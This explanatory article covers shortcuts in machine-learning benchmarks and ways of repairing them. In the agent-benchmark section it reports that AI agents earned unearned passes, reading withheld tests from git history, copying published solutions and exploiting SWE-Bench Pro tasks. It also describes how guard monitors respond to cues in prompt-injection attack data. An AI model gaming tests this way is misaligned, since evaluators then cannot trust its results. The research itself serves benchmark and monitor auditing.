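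Their final benchmark also depends heavily on filtering, which kept only 1,000 of 4,432 candidate questions. Without the image, models score 5.2% on these questions, far below the 20% that guessing would score on one of the three source datasets. Removing cues should lower accuracy only to about the guessing rate, so the selection probably favored questions that models get wrong. It may also have favored faulty questions, because in a sample of 70 model errors, problems with the question or data caused 29, the largest group. Models even scored slightly higher with only the image and options (28.5%) than when they also had the question text (26.6%).

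Rewriting can also introduce new flaws. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) use language models to check multiple-choice questions against 19 writing rules from education research. They asked three models to correct questions from TruthfulQA and told the models which rules each question broke.

| Rewriting model | Two or more errors, before | Two or more errors, after | No errors, after | At least one new error |
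|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

Language models made these judgments, and they are imperfect. On writing errors, the best one reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 with human annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* therefore cautions that the figures don't show how an expert would rate the repairs.

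Published revisions of benchmarks had similar side effects. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding wrong options written by language models, and ten models averaged 79% accuracy on the old version and 63% on the new one. But by BenchMarker's count, the share of questions with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about an element's change in atomic number, the correct answer was "zero", and an option added as a wrong answer, "does not change", meant the same thing. GoldenSwag, a revision of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, cut the share of questions with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, but grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. Balepur and colleagues suggest that GoldenSwag's automated filtering may be responsible.

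They also found that a simple shortcut test can flag far too many questions. On TruthfulQA, models could choose the right answer from the options alone 83% of the time. When the researchers also had the models guess the missing question, and counted a shortcut only if that guess was wrong, the figure fell to 6%. This second test may miss some shortcuts, since a model can guess the question correctly and still choose the answer by its wording. But deleting every question that models can answer from the options would remove most of the benchmark, including many questions that the models had effectively reconstructed and answered.

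### Adding counterexamples

Counterexamples can weaken a shortcut without discarding any data. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tested this on CIFAR-10, where they created a shortcut by adding a small, faint patch to the training photographs of automobiles. To see whether the classifier had learned the shortcut, they added the same patch to 9,000 test photographs of other classes and measured the share of predictions that changed. This share, the *shortcut sensitivity*, was 0.335, compared with 0.012 for the classifier before it had trained on patches.

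They then continued training with a few extra, correctly labelled photographs. About half showed automobiles without the patch, and the rest showed other things with it. A matched control used the same photographs and labels but no patches.

| Extra photographs | Sensitivity after counterexamples | Sensitivity after matched control |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 |

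The control helped somewhat, perhaps because it included automobiles without a patch. Adding more control photographs made no further difference, whereas adding more counterexamples did. Adding 50 counterexamples also raised accuracy on automobiles from 48.3% to 80.5%. Ordinary photographs achieved more than a third of the drop from 0.335 to 0.101. Without the control, a reader could easily have credited the whole drop to the counterexamples.

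The model still relied somewhat on the patch even with 200 counterexamples. The conditions were also unusually favorable, because the researchers knew the shortcut and could produce counterexamples at will. Zhang and colleagues say the experiment doesn't provide a general way to discover unknown errors.

Researchers often make counterexamples by editing existing items, and some edits accidentally change the evidence while keeping the old label. Alavi calculates how many such bad edits a training set can tolerate in the linear model described earlier. If the core signal matches the label with probability *p* and the remaining shortcuts have a total weight of *R*, the share of bad edits must stay below:

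(p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1), where σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R))

In the invented bird photographs, the core signal is right 80% of the time. If edits randomize the background but leave a watermark that is right 75% of the time, the limit is (0.80 − 0.75) / 0.60, or about 8%. Randomizing the watermark as well raises the limit to 50%. So a partial repair needs much more accurate edits than a complete one.

Noise-free data can be even more fragile. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single bad edit among 1,000 items reduced worst-group accuracy to zero, although penalizing large weights restored some tolerance. Alavi recommends auditing a random sample of the edits before training on them.

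New counterexamples are most useful when a dataset has few or none. If it already has enough, reweighting them can have a similar effect.

### Rebuilding the labels or the environment

If the labeling rule causes the problem, the benchmark's makers have to change it and apply the new rule to every affected item, as Wang did by shrinking the oversized boxes in the grape dataset. For a benchmark like Shao's synthetic HotpotQA, they would derive each label from its passage. They could check the new rule by substituting a passage that supports a different answer and seeing whether the label changes.

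The most careful tests of such repairs come from agent benchmarks. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 records of agents passing tasks, looking for unearned passes, then followed three tasks through repair and retesting. They distinguish *route closure*, where repeating the recorded exploit no longer works, from *empirical channel closure*, where no new attempt reaches the protected information by any route.

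In one task, an agent had read the protected material in the project's git history, the stored record of changes to its code. An early repair appeared to work because it blocked this route and the agent's command failed when repeated. But a readable copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. After the researchers removed the copy, new attempts by two models never reached the protected material, and one of them solved the task honestly.

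A handful of attempts that find no leak is still fairly weak evidence that there isn't one. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding a leak, seven attempts will all miss it about a third of the time. It would take 20 attempts to reduce the chance of missing it below 5%.

A repair can also make a task impossible. In a robot-modelling task, three models had copied a published description from three different repositories, so the researchers blocked all outside network access. Only one of nine new attempts then passed, but it showed that an agent could still solve the task without the shortcut. Checking that the grader still accepts the official solution doesn't show this.

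Repairs need retesting as models change, because an exploit that one model never attempts may be common in the next. Luo and colleagues examined tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, that all the compared models had passed. The share of tasks with a confirmed exploit was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for the later Claude Fable 5, and 11% for Fable 5.1, which had a slightly different set of tasks. Luo and colleagues did not standardize access to the network or git history, so these differences may not come from the models alone.

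### A procedure for judging a deletion

Anyone who deletes a high-risk group from training data can test the result in five steps:

1. Choose the test sets before deleting anything, keep them fixed, and report in-distribution and OOD error separately.
2. Delete the same number of items at random, retrain, and repeat with several random draws.
3. Recompute the shortcut statistic on the remaining items, preferably with a partial-input model that played no part in choosing the deletions.
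4. Rerun the evidence shuffle with a strong reader, both overall and within the affected groups.
5. Describe the deleted items, including their labels, topics, difficulty and sources, and count the counterexamples that remain.

The next table applies this to a larger version of the invented benchmark, with 10,000 training questions. Of these, 6,000 ask for names or dates and 4,000 are yes/no questions, with 3,800 labelled "yes" and 200 labelled "no". As before, 95% of the yes/no answers are "yes" in the in-distribution test and 50% in the OOD test. We assume that the model gets 30% of yes/no questions wrong after training on a balanced, correctly labelled set, and guesses at random if it has no useful training on them. ΔEvi is for the yes/no questions in the OOD test.

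| Training data | In-distribution error | OOD error | OOD gap | Best yes/no accuracy from question type | ΔEvi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 questions | 8% | 26% | 18 points | 95% | 0 |
| 3,600 random questions deleted | 9.2% | 27.2% | 18 points | 95% | 0 |
| All 4,000 yes/no questions deleted | 26% | 26% | 0 | None left | 0 |
| 3,600 "yes" questions deleted, labels match passages | 18% | 18% | 0 | 50% | 0.20 |
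| 3,600 "yes" questions deleted, labels ignore passages | 26% | 26% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

All three targeted deletions close the OOD gap, but only one reduces OOD error. In the other two, the gap closes because the model gets worse on familiar questions. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), a paper on models of how students learn, likewise recommends reporting the gap between groups together with each group's error.

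Random deletion slightly raises OOD error, so the drop from 26% to 18% depends on which questions were deleted. Deleting all the yes/no questions would need its own control with 4,000 randomly deleted questions. The same comparison is useful for test sets, as the random removals on VSI-Bench showed.

When Balepur and colleagues removed questions with two or more writing errors, the ranking of ten models had a correlation of 0.927 with the original ranking, compared with 0.986 after random removal. This doesn't prove that removing the errors caused the change, because subsets of equal size can still differ in other ways. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* therefore recommends testing models on original and repaired versions of the same questions. An auditor who can't repair the whole benchmark could do this for a sample.

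After the "yes" questions are deleted, the shortcut statistic is 50% whether or not the labels match their passages. The evidence shuffle distinguishes the two cases, with a ΔEvi of 0.20 when the labels match and zero when they don't. The shuffle needs a strong reader, since a weak one made SNLI's premises look irrelevant. Neither test can show whether the benchmark still covers what its makers wanted to measure, so it is important to describe the deleted items. In a medical dataset, deleting every X-ray with a chest drain would remove many patients who had already been treated.

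Even the successful deletion raises in-distribution error from 8% to 18%. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how often the model will receive questions like those in each test.

### Checking the OOD test

The procedure works only if the shortcut fails in the OOD test. Suppose its makers used new passages but kept the same question-writing habits, so that 95% of the yes/no answers were again "yes". The original model would have 8% error on both tests. The successful deletion would raise error on both to 18%, so the auditor would reject the best repair in the table.

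Real question-answering tests can share shortcuts in this way. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on SQuAD, a benchmark where the answer is a span of text in a passage. They measured each model's reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they compared the model's accuracy on SQuAD validation questions that the shortcut could answer with its accuracy on those it couldn't. They also tested the models on five other datasets commonly used as OOD tests.

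To see whether the OOD datasets shared SQuAD's shortcuts, they trained new models on each dataset and measured how much these models relied on the shortcuts. A model trained on SQuAD lost an average of 3.2% of its accuracy when the shortcuts failed. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost 15.3% and 16.2%, so training on these datasets led to more reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts than training on SQuAD did. Models trained on Natural Questions also lost 3.2%, and those trained on the other two datasets lost slightly less.

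The OOD datasets also varied greatly in how well they identified the models that relied least on shortcuts. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The tau between models' ranking by score and their ranking by shortcut reliance was above 0.8 for TriviaQA, 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions, compared with 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation set. Choosing the top model by its score on NewsQA or Natural Questions could mean choosing one that relied on shortcuts 23% more.

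Models trained on TriviaQA learned the shortcuts strongly, yet the dataset was surprisingly good for ranking models. A shared shortcut therefore doesn't make a dataset useless as a test, and Štefánik and colleagues found no clear relation between how strongly models learn shortcuts from a dataset and how well it works for ranking them. But when datasets share a shortcut, a small OOD gap is poor evidence of robustness by itself. It is better to split the OOD test set the way Štefánik and colleagues split SQuAD, and report the error separately on questions where the shortcut fails.

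### Whether a model uses the shortcut

A model might not use a shortcut that exists in the data. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) separate three questions about a cue: whether it predicts the labels, whether a model's decisions are associated with it, and whether changing only the cue changes those decisions. They studied *guards*, models that approve or block an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them.

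In LinuxArena, a collection of agent records that includes both attacks and honest work, attacks tended to use shorter commands. Command length alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.910. Within groups of records with similar command lengths, an existing monitor still had an AUC of 0.896, compared with 0.607 for length, so the monitor was evidently using more than this shortcut.

The main experiment used AgentDojo-Traj, a set of 1,220 agent steps labelled safe or unsafe. A tag reading "INFORMATION" surrounds the outside text that attackers control. It appears in all 352 unsafe steps and in 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference was about 10 percentage points.

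These associations could have other causes, since steps with the tag also differ in their requests and actions. So Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 64 steps with the tag, half safe and half unsafe, and replaced its wording with "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT". They ran each version three times, along with a placebo that changed only the spacing of the data. The new wording lowered Haiku's blocking rate by 8.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the placebo, and all of the change occurred on safe steps. Luna's rate didn't change on average, despite its earlier association with the tag.

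The edit tests sensitivity to the tag's wording, not its presence. Because the new wording describes the text's source more explicitly, Haiku's reaction isn't necessarily a mistake. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also chose the 64 steps to balance labels and subject areas, so the effect may be a different size in the whole dataset. But the contrast with Luna shows that an association alone doesn't establish that a particular model relies on a cue.

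Deletion would be a particularly bad response here, because removing every step with the tag would leave 547 safe steps and no unsafe ones, so a guard that never blocked anything would score 100%.
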